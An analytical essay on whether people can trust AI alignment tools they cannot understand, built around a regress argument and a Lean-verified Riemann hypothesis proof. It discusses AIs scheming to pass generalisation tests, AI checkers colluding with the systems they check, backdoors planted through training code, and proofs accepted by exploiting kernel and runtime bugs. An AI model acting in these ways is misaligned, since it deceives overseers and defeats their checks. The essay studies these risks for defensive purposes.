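# Can we trust alignment tools that are themselves beyond human understanding?

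## The problem of checking an AI with tools nobody understands

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their builders and users intend. For most of the field's short history, people read what a model wrote and rewarded or corrected it. That stops working once the output is too long or too difficult for people to judge, and most plans for that situation give part of the checking to other AI systems. Researchers already use AI to grade answers, search for bad behaviour, explain what happens inside neural networks and run alignment experiments. AI systems used this way are alignment tools, a term that covers any system or method people use to make an AI behave as intended or to check that it does. If people cannot understand the tools either, they need some other reason to rely on them, and it is not obvious what that could be.

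Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, already uses AI systems to check its new models. Jan Leike, who leads its alignment science team, described the process in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). An AI auditing agent puts a new model into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown or a job as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to draw it into misbehaving. Another language model then judges the transcript. Call the new model A, and the auditor and judge together B. Leike considers B very imperfect but the best overall measure of alignment available. For now people can check B because they can read the transcripts, though Leike also reports that Claude does most of the reading. Once models act in ways people do not understand, Leike warns, improving A against B's scores would mean optimizing for a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. People who turned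 to B because they could not judge A would then be unable to judge B either.

Software engineers face the same problem on a small scale. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents write verifiers, the programs that decide whether other agents have completed a task. A coding agent normally checks its work by running tests, but there are no tests for a verifier. When agents use a flawed verifier to improve themselves, they get better at exploiting the flaw.

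### The regress argument

When a tool is too complex to understand, people need another tool to give them a good reason to rely on it. If that second tool is also too complex to understand, they need a third, and so on. This regress is the general difficulty. Four premises are enough to state the argument.

1. Some AI systems will do work that people cannot judge directly.
2. People are justified in relying on work they cannot judge only if something else vouches for it.
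3. Whatever can vouch for such work is a tool whose own work people cannot judge directly.
4. A chain of vouching that never reaches something people can check for themselves justifies nothing.

People are therefore not justified in relying on those systems. Anyone who wants to rely on them has to reject at least one of the four premises, and each premise has been rejected in at least one existing proposal.

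Leike rejects premise 1, at least for the period that matters to his plan. Under that plan, people need only build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can still read, and can leave the alignment of anything smarter to it. Premise 2, which demands a voucher, does not hold if people may defer to a system. Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, in *Automation collapse* (2024), put deference at the top of four levels of automated safety work. At that level, people trust the AIs to know when they are right and do not check the results. They set that level aside because it requires more capable AI than plans for automated alignment usually start with. Deference also raises the question of how anyone found out that the AIs deserved it, and a good answer would itself be a voucher.

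More technical work supports rejecting premise 3 than rejecting any other premise. A simple thing can sometimes verify a complicated one, as when a small program checks a very long proof. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes protocols that let a weak verifier check a claim about a computation it could never reproduce, by inspecting only a small part of the computation. Anyone who hopes that many opaque and imperfect checkers can support one another rejects premise 4.

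The most ambitious defence of premise 3 is mathematical. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from Rice's theorem: no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's input-output behaviour has a given property, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. Safe behaviour is such a property. Gumbau Mezquita then argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must also be a general AI, so the theorem applies to the supervisor too, and no finite chain of supervisors can provide an unconditional certificate of safety.

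The result rules out only a checker that is infallible, complete and tractable over every possible system, and an overseer (the person or weaker system that must judge a stronger system's work) seldom needs one. Similarly, no algorithm can decide in general whether a mathematical statement has a proof, but an algorithm can check a proof that somebody supplies. The checker avoids this limit by rejecting any statement that comes without a proof. Roman Yampolskiy, whom Gumbau Mezquita credits with the term "unverifiability", granted a related point in a comment on Leike's 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, which is that designers do not face an arbitrary AI "as if gifted to us by aliens" and can build one for the properties they want. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be certified at one moment, but objects that the certificate lapses when the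 system modifies itself.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a regress from a more modest starting point. The paper treats every agent as a partition of the possible inputs into classes, where the agent cannot tell apart inputs in the same class. An evaluator must therefore give the same verdict on any two inputs in one of its classes. A system with a finer partition than its evaluator's can ignore its extra distinctions and pass for a coarser one. But a system that cannot tell apart two inputs the evaluator separates cannot hide this, since it has to answer both in the same way. So a pass sets a lower bound on how finely a system discriminates, but no upper bound. Finding the evaluator's own limit would take an evaluator with a finer partition, whose limit would be just as hard to find. This is awkward in practice because a pass from an evaluator too coarse for the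 job looks just like a pass from an adequate one.

Philosophers have long recognised that a chain of justification must either stop at something people accept, loop back on itself, or never end. In AI oversight, the chain might stop at a program short enough to read or at test questions with known answers. It loops if system B is used to check system A, and A or a closely related system is used to check B. It never ends if every system used as a check is itself checked by another.

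Nobody can build an endless chain of auditors, because only so many exist at any time, so in practice the chain ends with a machine that nothing has checked. Loops, in which auditors check one another, are easy to build, and a company that audits its models with closely related ones is partway to building one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that using AI to verify AI makes verification appear better than it is. If the checker and the system it checks share failure modes, they tend to make the same mistakes, and the real quality of the work can fall while the measured quality holds steady. By Mahran's test, another checker adds something exactly when it distinguishes two inputs that no existing checker distinguishes, so extra copies of the same model add nothing.

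The remaining option is to stop the chain of checks at some point. Where it stops matters a great deal, because people can come to accept something merely by getting used to it. The chain grounds out only if it ends in something a human can understand and check directly.

### What it means to understand a tool

A person can understand a tool by following every step of its output, by knowing why it works, or by knowing only that it works and under what conditions. People often have one of these kinds of understanding without another. Nobody follows the arithmetic when a computer runs a statistical test of whether a thousand-digit number is prime, but Leike's 2022 essay points out that people can learn how such tests work and accept the result as sufficient evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the opposite case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*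 (2022). Someone in the thirteenth century who was shown a correct design for an air conditioner would still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits physical laws nobody then knew. The same person could trace every pipe in the drawing, though, and would know that the machine works after using it for a summer.

Testing a tool shows only that it works under the conditions people have tried. Leike discusses a hypothetical AI that designs a drug by predicting human biology in detail and cannot explain the result. Trials could show that the drug works, but they could not detect side effects that act very slowly.

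Being beyond human understanding is therefore a less serious problem for some tools than for others. If a tool takes too many steps to follow but people understand its principle, as with the primality test, the regress can still end at that principle. The problem is worse for a tool that people know only by its track record, because they most want alignment tools in situations the record doesn't cover.

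In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, also distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which judges a piece of work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which judges the system or procedure that produced it. He gives the example of checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate. One can read it and try to understand the claims, or look into the professors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect is unlikely to be able to invent a story like that. A superintelligent suspect could invent it easily, so the detail and consistency would be much weaker evidence. Even a reader who understands every line of an AI's output therefore relies partly on a belief about the AI when judging it.

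When an AI's output is too hard to read, the natural alternative seems to be evaluating the process that produced it. Carlsmith treats this as a question of generalisation. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1, check whether it also does well on level 2, and take that as evidence about level 3. This method fails if the AI is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective, because it can do well at level 2 so that people will rely on it at level 3.

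Even without scheming, the step from level 2 to level 3 needs an argument. A commenter under *Automation collapse* pointed out that we can get evidence that a process is safe either by inspecting its specification or by running it and observing what it produces, and that in the second case we still need a reason to think those particular observations show safety. Irving and his co-authors conclude that if AIs invent the alignment methods and people validate them only by tests, the whole arrangement of AI, tests and training environment deserves the same scrutiny as a method that people wrote themselves. This helps because people who can't read a tool's output may still be able to examine an argument about how far its track record generalizes.

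### The superalignment plan

OpenAI announced a research programme on this problem on 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote that existing techniques rely on human supervision and that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". They proposed building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", running it on vast amounts of computing power, and having it work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team gave itself four years, a deadline Leike put at mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

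Much of the plan for making the automated researcher reliable depended on more automation. In training, AI systems would help evaluate other AI systems. This is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let overseers judge work they could not judge unaided. For validation, automated searches would look for problems in the model's behaviour and internals. People would know the right answer in advance only for the last safeguard, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its techniques caught them. This test ends the regress of AI systems checking other AI systems, as long as the planted faults resemble the ones that arise on their own.

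The team later collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) recounts, and Leike went to Anthropic with much the same aim. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes that aim as a model that is as good as people at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research ...". This trust is more than reliance, which only means acting on the expectation that something will work, because Leike would base it on the model being sufficiently aligned. How anyone would establish that remains open. The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do safety research independently, and no consensus on what would be "good enough".

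Simon Lermen objected in *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* (2025) that the plan needs verifiable metrics and well-specified objectives before the automated researchers start, and that nobody has agreed on what those researchers would do. Leike partly answers this by saying that progress in several areas of alignment research is now measurable. But his measure for the alignment of models in actual use is automated auditing, which is B again.

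### Whether checking is easier than producing

The plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation, a principle Leike defended in 2022. If this holds for alignment research, AIs can produce the research and people can keep control by using their more limited effort to evaluate it.

Yudkowsky had already denied this for the outputs that would matter most. *AGI Ruin* concerns "pivotal acts", actions large enough to remove the danger from unsafe AI. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot perform such an act today, so an AI would have to plan it using facts they do not know, and they could not work out everything it would cause. If people can fully foresee an AI's plans in some domain, the AI is weaker than they are in that domain. He concludes that people cannot check any output powerful enough to achieve a pivotal act. He does not think a second AI would help either, because sufficiently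 capable AIs could make a deal. For example, an AI that designed a dangerous machine might commit to sharing half the universe with whichever AI checker approved the design.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that no single act has to be pivotal, because AI systems can lower the risk through many ordinary contributions, including alignment research. On checking those contributions, he appeals to experience in research and development, where he says "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

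Leike offers more specific evidence. For a large class of formal problems, known as NP, a proposed answer is quick to check, even when, as most computer scientists believe, it can be very slow to find. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. His most interesting example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, because it concerns research. A paper there takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and its reviews about twelve, yet separate committees judging the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. This is less impressive than Leike makes it sound, because if committees accept about a quarter of submissions, two of them deciding at random would agree on roughly 62%. Committees can also agree and be wrong, since reviewers who learned the same habits can miss the same mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former member of the superalignment team,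 wrote that he could tell in a couple of hours whether a paper was any good. *Note on something from the superalignment section* replied that whole fields have followed bad papers for years, as psychology did before its replication crisis.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the problem extends well beyond research. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that most of the things in his house, from the refrigerator to the flip-flops, are bad in ways that he never noticed and that would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so makers have no reason to fix these flaws. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get work with similar unnoticed flaws. Some of his readers answered that a purchase can be well worth making without being the best one possible. That is a fair point about household goods, but it is less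 reassuring for a safety method that has to work.

Suppose an AI claims that a number several hundred digits long is not prime, and supplies two factors. Anyone with a computer can multiply them and settle whether the claim is true, regardless of how the AI found them or whether it was scheming. So an AI's superior knowledge does not by itself prevent people from checking its work.

The AI might also write the code that will train its successor. Leike points out that someone who controls only the randomness in a training run can plant a backdoor in the resulting model, and that a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it. If running the code is the danger, the reviewer can't run it to see what happens either. Leike concedes that in such a case it could be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw. Christiano's appeal to research and development is also much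 weaker here, because people in those fields do so much of their checking by building the thing and trying it.

The two examples differ in their specification, the exact statement of what a piece of work must achieve. The specification for the factors fits on one line and covers everything anybody wanted to know. The one for the training code would have to say what the successor should do and also rule out everything it should not. Wentworth makes the same point about code from a human contractor, saying that stating what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the program, and that he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to try. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on students who use AI in university mathematics, similarly finds that oversight takes little skill where an easy check happens to exist, but a great deal where AI is most tempting to trust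 and its errors are hardest to see.

Researchers call a task crisp if it has clear criteria of success that experts agree on, and fuzzy if it doesn't. The principle that checking is easier than doing seems right for crisp tasks but unproven for fuzzy ones. Leike, the principle's chief defender, provides the best evidence for this doubt about fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved* he calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task, and reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for such tasks without making much progress. He hopes to get around this by turning as much of the research as possible into things people can measure. The fuzzy work that remains would be a risk even without a scheming AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents with no hidden aims could still lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe.

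In a 2022 essay, Leike imagined a clear-cut case, an AI that only proves theorems. People would not need to follow its reasoning or judge its motives, because a proof checker could verify each proof mechanically.

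## A machine-checked proof too long to read: the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Something very close to Leike's imagined case happened on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Apart from a four-page note, the proof consisted of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of this function lie on a single line in the complex plane, except for the trivial zeros, whose locations are well known.

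*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the code found 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Reading one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude. It ran past 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. He acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

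The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. They wrote in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof, though none of them had read it. Their confidence was justified, and their reasons for it had very little to do with what they thought of Alpöge or Claude.

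### What a proof assistant checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer does the checking, using software called a proof assistant. People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, Hales's theorem on packing spheres, took about 20 work-years and half a million lines. AI has made this much faster. In 2026, Anthropic used it to generate 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

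Every object in Lean has a type, such as "natural number". Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type too, and a proof of the statement, called a proof term, is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check it, the computer only has to confirm that the function takes and returns objects of the right types, which is tedious but requires no mathematical insight.

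People rarely write proof terms directly. They write shorter instructions, which a large part of Lean called the front end expands into proof terms. The kernel, a small program, then checks the terms against a fixed list of rules. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), calls the component that builds the terms untrusted by design, because soundness cannot depend on it refusing to build a bad term. The proof's author is untrusted in the same way, so a proof term from a scheming AI has to satisfy the same rules as one from a careful mathematician.

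So premise 3 of the regress argument, that people cannot judge whatever vouches for work they cannot judge, fails for proofs in Lean. A person can read the kernel, the program that checks the 17 million unreadable lines. The trusted base of a checking process is the part that must be correct for the result to be believed and that nothing else in the process checks. At first sight, the trusted base here contains only the kernel and the statement of the theorem, not the proof.

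### Buzzard's four questions

A kernel's approval is easy to overinterpret. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to interpret it in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), using four questions that apply to any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid? The Lean and Mathlib communities went through all four.

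Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, only a few lines long, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. It says that if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because every function in Lean has a value at every point, even where mathematicians would leave it undefined, as they do for the zeta function at 1. Anyone writing a definition in Lean has to deal with such points, and it is easy to make a mistake. This definition was in the library before the proof existed, so nobody could have introduced a mistake to suit the proof.

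Code this large is hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code and all got the same export file, which contains the raw proof in a form other programs can check.

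Code can also compile but prove something other than what it appears to prove, for instance if it redefines a term. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the theorem's statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly that statement.

Volunteers tested the proof's validity by running the export file through several checkers written in different programming languages. The file contains only data, so malicious code hidden in the original source could not interfere. Maier adds that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a text search found no "sorry", the keyword Lean users write to mark a gap in a proof. But some of the code skipped the front end's usual checks, which left the kernels as the only safeguard.

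The two accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the programs that had. According to Maier, its run over the full export was still unfinished on the morning of 22 November, although Lean's own checker had replayed every module and four other kernels had accepted the export. Buzzard was waiting for one of the unfinished runs. Maier reports that no check had rejected the proof by then.

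In Carlsmith's terms, this was output-focused evaluation, because nobody had to assess the process that produced the proof. But the evaluators read only one statement and relied on programs to check the proof instead of reading it themselves.

### A bug in the kernel

Four months earlier, one of those programs had failed. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was worthless because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

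Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its objects. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some of these definitions are nested, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To handle a nested definition, the kernel generates auxiliary types. According to de Moura's postmortem, this step dropped any parameter that the definition named but never used, before the kernel had checked it. An author could put an ill-formed expression in that position and get the kernel to accept a proof of False, from which anything follows. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour.

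As a second defence, careful users could also run a proof through nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in Rust. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof, because of a bug unrelated to the official kernel's. It was missing a check on a different kind of expression, and the proof exploited this with an expression placed exactly where the official kernel never inspected. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code from it.

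The lean4lean failure is an example of correlated error, in which several checkers make the same mistake because they share something, such as data, methods or, in this case, code. The usual remedy is to use checkers that have less in common. The nanoda failure shows the limits of that remedy. An honest mistake will hardly ever hit two unrelated bugs at once, but somebody trying to get an invalid proof accepted needs to find only one that hits both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Lean's (2026) release note for the fixed version also warned that the bug could defeat comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

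Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs so that a second program can check them to towing a spare car, then finding when the first breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. Isabelle follows an older approach that doesn't need stored proofs, because the programming language ensures that only the rules of inference can create a theorem.

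De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had since used a cybersecurity AI to find several more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately searching for mistakes, so Paulson can still say that no second checker has saved anyone from an error in ordinary use. But when a proof's author may be an AI looking for loopholes, a checker's performance in a deliberate search matters most. Stored proofs were also useful in November, because without the export file, volunteers would have had nothing to give to a second checker.

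Until 2026, people had found very few bugs of this kind in Lean, according to Joachim Breitner, who works on it. Then AI models became good at finding them. A few days before the Collatz affair, Lean (2026) credited Patrick Hulin and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in another release note with finding a different kernel bug. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to wonder whether an AI agent told to prove something difficult might look for a bug instead. He has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

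### A checker with its own proof

Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. His first attempt, in the summer of 2026, was a more modest checker that would justify each step it took in a second, simpler logic based on set theory. Whenever it simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. This would have proved little about the checker in general, but any proof it accepted would have been safe. It could process a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up.

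Its successor, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) states the theorem that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means mathematicians can interpret the whole collection as statements about sets so that all its theorems are true. False cannot be true under any interpretation, so con-leche never accepts a proof of False. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, such as the one behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche also executes fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib.

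De Moura credits Claude with writing both con-leche and its correctness proof, under "heavy supervision" by Breitner. When volunteers checked whether a proof by Claude was sound, two of the checkers they used were con-leche and con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that Breitner made using AI. This sounds like the worst kind of circularity, in which models from one family are used to check one another's work.

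Nobody has to take Claude's word that con-leche is correct, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof. An unknown bug in that kernel would undermine con-leche only if con-leche's correctness proof used the bug, so the check is less circular than it looks, even though people wanted con-leche as insurance against such bugs. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the July bug. An author had to bypass the front end and send definitions directly to the kernel, which does not happen by accident.

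An AI could do it on purpose, and other kernels can help guard against that. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers against one another, includes the con-leche code among its test inputs. The official kernel, nanoda and most of the other checkers accept it. Con-leche also accepts its own code, but that adds no evidence. The arena currently lists 36 checkers, written in languages that include Haskell, COBOL and Fortran, although several are variants of one another. Its test suite contains 97 invalid proofs, all of which the official kernel and nanoda reject. Con-leche rejects 94 and gives no verdict on the other three, while the Fortran checker wrongly accepts six.

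Con-leche's proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent system as strong as Lean from proving its own consistency. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, addresses how much one has to assume. It starts from the known result that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Equiconsistent means that if either system contains a contradiction, so does the other. Equiconsistent systems can still prove different theorems, but the paper shows that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

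The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind, Robin's inequality, which concerns the divisors of whole numbers. So a reader who accepts the extended set theory has no further reason to worry about Lean's logic here. This is one place where the regress ends in something people understand. Nobody can prove that set theory is consistent without assuming at least as much, but its axioms fit on a page and mathematicians have studied them for about a century.

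### Thompson's compiler

Bresolin and Mamino's title alludes to a lecture about a different weak point. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how to hide a backdoor that reading source code will never reveal. A compiler translates source code into something a machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a secret password. He then altered it again so that whenever it compiled its own source code, it inserted both alterations into the new copy. After that he could restore the compiler's original source code. Anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another compiler with both alterations.

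Con-leche has the same weak point. Its proof covers the algorithm in its source code, but people run the program that Lean's compiler produces from that code. De Moura says that bugs might remain in the compiler or in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one such bug, which the security firm Trail of Bits found with the help of GPT-5.6. One of Lean's functions for extracting part of a text failed when given an extremely large position. Although the kernel's rules were not at fault, the firm exploited this bug to make Lean display its blue check marks next to a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

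Programmers have found two good answers to Thompson. David A. Wheeler worked out the first, diverse double-compiling, in the 2000s. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting program will not match the suspect byte for byte, but the two should behave identically if the suspect faithfully implements its source code. The tester then compiles the same source code with both the new program and the suspect. These two outputs should match byte for byte, and if they don't, something is wrong. A hidden backdoor survives this test only if the second compiler contains a matching one.

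The second answer is to start from a tiny program. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building software, showed that they could build their entire collection of programs from a seed program of 357 bytes. The seed can do almost nothing except help to build a slightly better program, which helps to build the next, and so on up to a modern compiler. Anybody with a reference manual can read all 357 bytes in a few hours. The build still depends on a processor and a running operating system that have not been examined in this way.

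Lean's developers have used both ideas. Con-ron is their counterpart to Wheeler's second compiler. After the AI translation, Breitner used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. The Rust and Lean compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug, so de Moura recommends running both checkers. The arena also includes a checker written in x86-64 assembly language, which needs no compiler. The small kernel corresponds to the seed, and de Moura's colleagues are working on simpler kernels.

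Of the two answers, only the seed lets the regress end in something a person has read. Using diverse tools makes a hidden fault less likely, unless someone has arranged for the faults to match, as the Collatz disproof showed is possible. In November that would have required a flaw in the proof to get past the official checker as well as nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, two of which had proofs of their own. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who kept the public record of the checks, put the chance of anything fishy at "approximately zero".

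### The statement stays with people

A kernel cannot check whether a statement is the one people wanted. Buzzard illustrates this with two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. Setting a, b and c to zero and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed.

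This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove the false version. A mistake that made a statement easier to prove than it should be would go unnoticed when the proof arrived. A reader can rule that out for the Riemann hypothesis by studying a short statement and some well-known definitions. Other theorems require much more study. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

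The company Axiom has already announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard says the file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of these lines contain the essential definitions. He has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

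That is quite good evidence against random slips. If the definition of one sporadic group were garbled, the list would probably omit a group that exists, so the theorem would be false and unprovable. It is much weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier, such as a definition of "finite simple group" that leaves out some difficult ones. It is weakest if one AI system writes both the definitions and the proof while under pressure to finish.

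The gap between what a paper claims and what Lean has checked need not be subtle. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a hurried reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

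OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, led to a more complicated dispute. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks, roughly, whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution, from a system of about 10,000 AI agents, together with a Lean proof. It wrote that its result "resolves" the prize problem through cases C and D of the official formulation, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. The alternative cases, in which the flow stays smooth, have no such force. In *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet*, De Domenico (2026) objected to the announcement. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed eligible for the $1 million prize only through a "controversial loophole".

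The dispute over the loophole is about whether the statement expresses the question mathematicians cared about, and people on either side can accept the Lean proof. The statement was more than twenty years old and came from an expert who had thought hard about the wording. If even that specification can let through an answer that many people find beside the point, a hastily written one is much less likely to rule such answers out.

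The Lean proof also turned out to be a poor guide to the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two step by step. Both have to control a term that contains the fluid's pressure multiplied by a cutoff function, which fades to zero far away. The written proof tries to bound the pressure times the fourth power of the cutoff function, but the Lean proof splits off only the second power, so it has to bound a different quantity. The written proof also relies on a result from the literature that the Lean proof does not use, and one of the bounds established in Lean doesn't appear to be used in proving the final theorem. None of this casts doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, but no kernel has checked the argument that a mathematician would read in the paper to learn why the theorem is true.

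### Proofs that nobody understands

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea that formal proofs could make computer programs trustworthy. They argued that a mathematical proof convinces people because mathematicians read it, explain it to colleagues, simplify it, generalise it and use it in other work, which tends to expose errors. They thought a formal verification of a program is so long and dull that nobody will do any of this, so it never earns the same confidence.

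The Riemann proof fits their description, but people had good reason to believe it within a day. The social process had taken place on the theorem's statement and the kernels rather than on the proof. Number theorists had vetted the Mathlib statement, and programmers had spent the summer attacking the kernels, rewriting them in other languages and fixing what they found. All of this work carries over from one theorem to the next, so it justifies far more effort than anyone would spend on a single program's proof. The objection still applies to the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the finite simple groups, which are dull to read and have had no such scrutiny.

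Another complaint is that a proof should give people understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable, and that mathematicians prize them because they give reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony. In principle, any mathematician can check a proof alone. Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from end to end when it came out.

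De Toffoli and Duede are right about what is missing, since a number theorist cannot learn from a list of 819,000 lemmas which ideas to use next. Their point about testimony is less clear-cut. They accept that mathematicians in practice take results from one another on trust, and a Lean proof is in one respect easier to check alone, because a sceptic can write a new kernel and run it. But few people own a machine large enough to compile 17 million lines, and everyone else has to believe those who do.

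People can rely on the theorem now and may also come to understand its proof later. According to Maier, Alpöge expects a massive simplification of the argument and plans a proper write-up and talks.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes a more personal objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He describes deduction as a dialogue between someone who wants to establish a claim and a sceptic who resists it, and regards Lean as a mechanised sceptic. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

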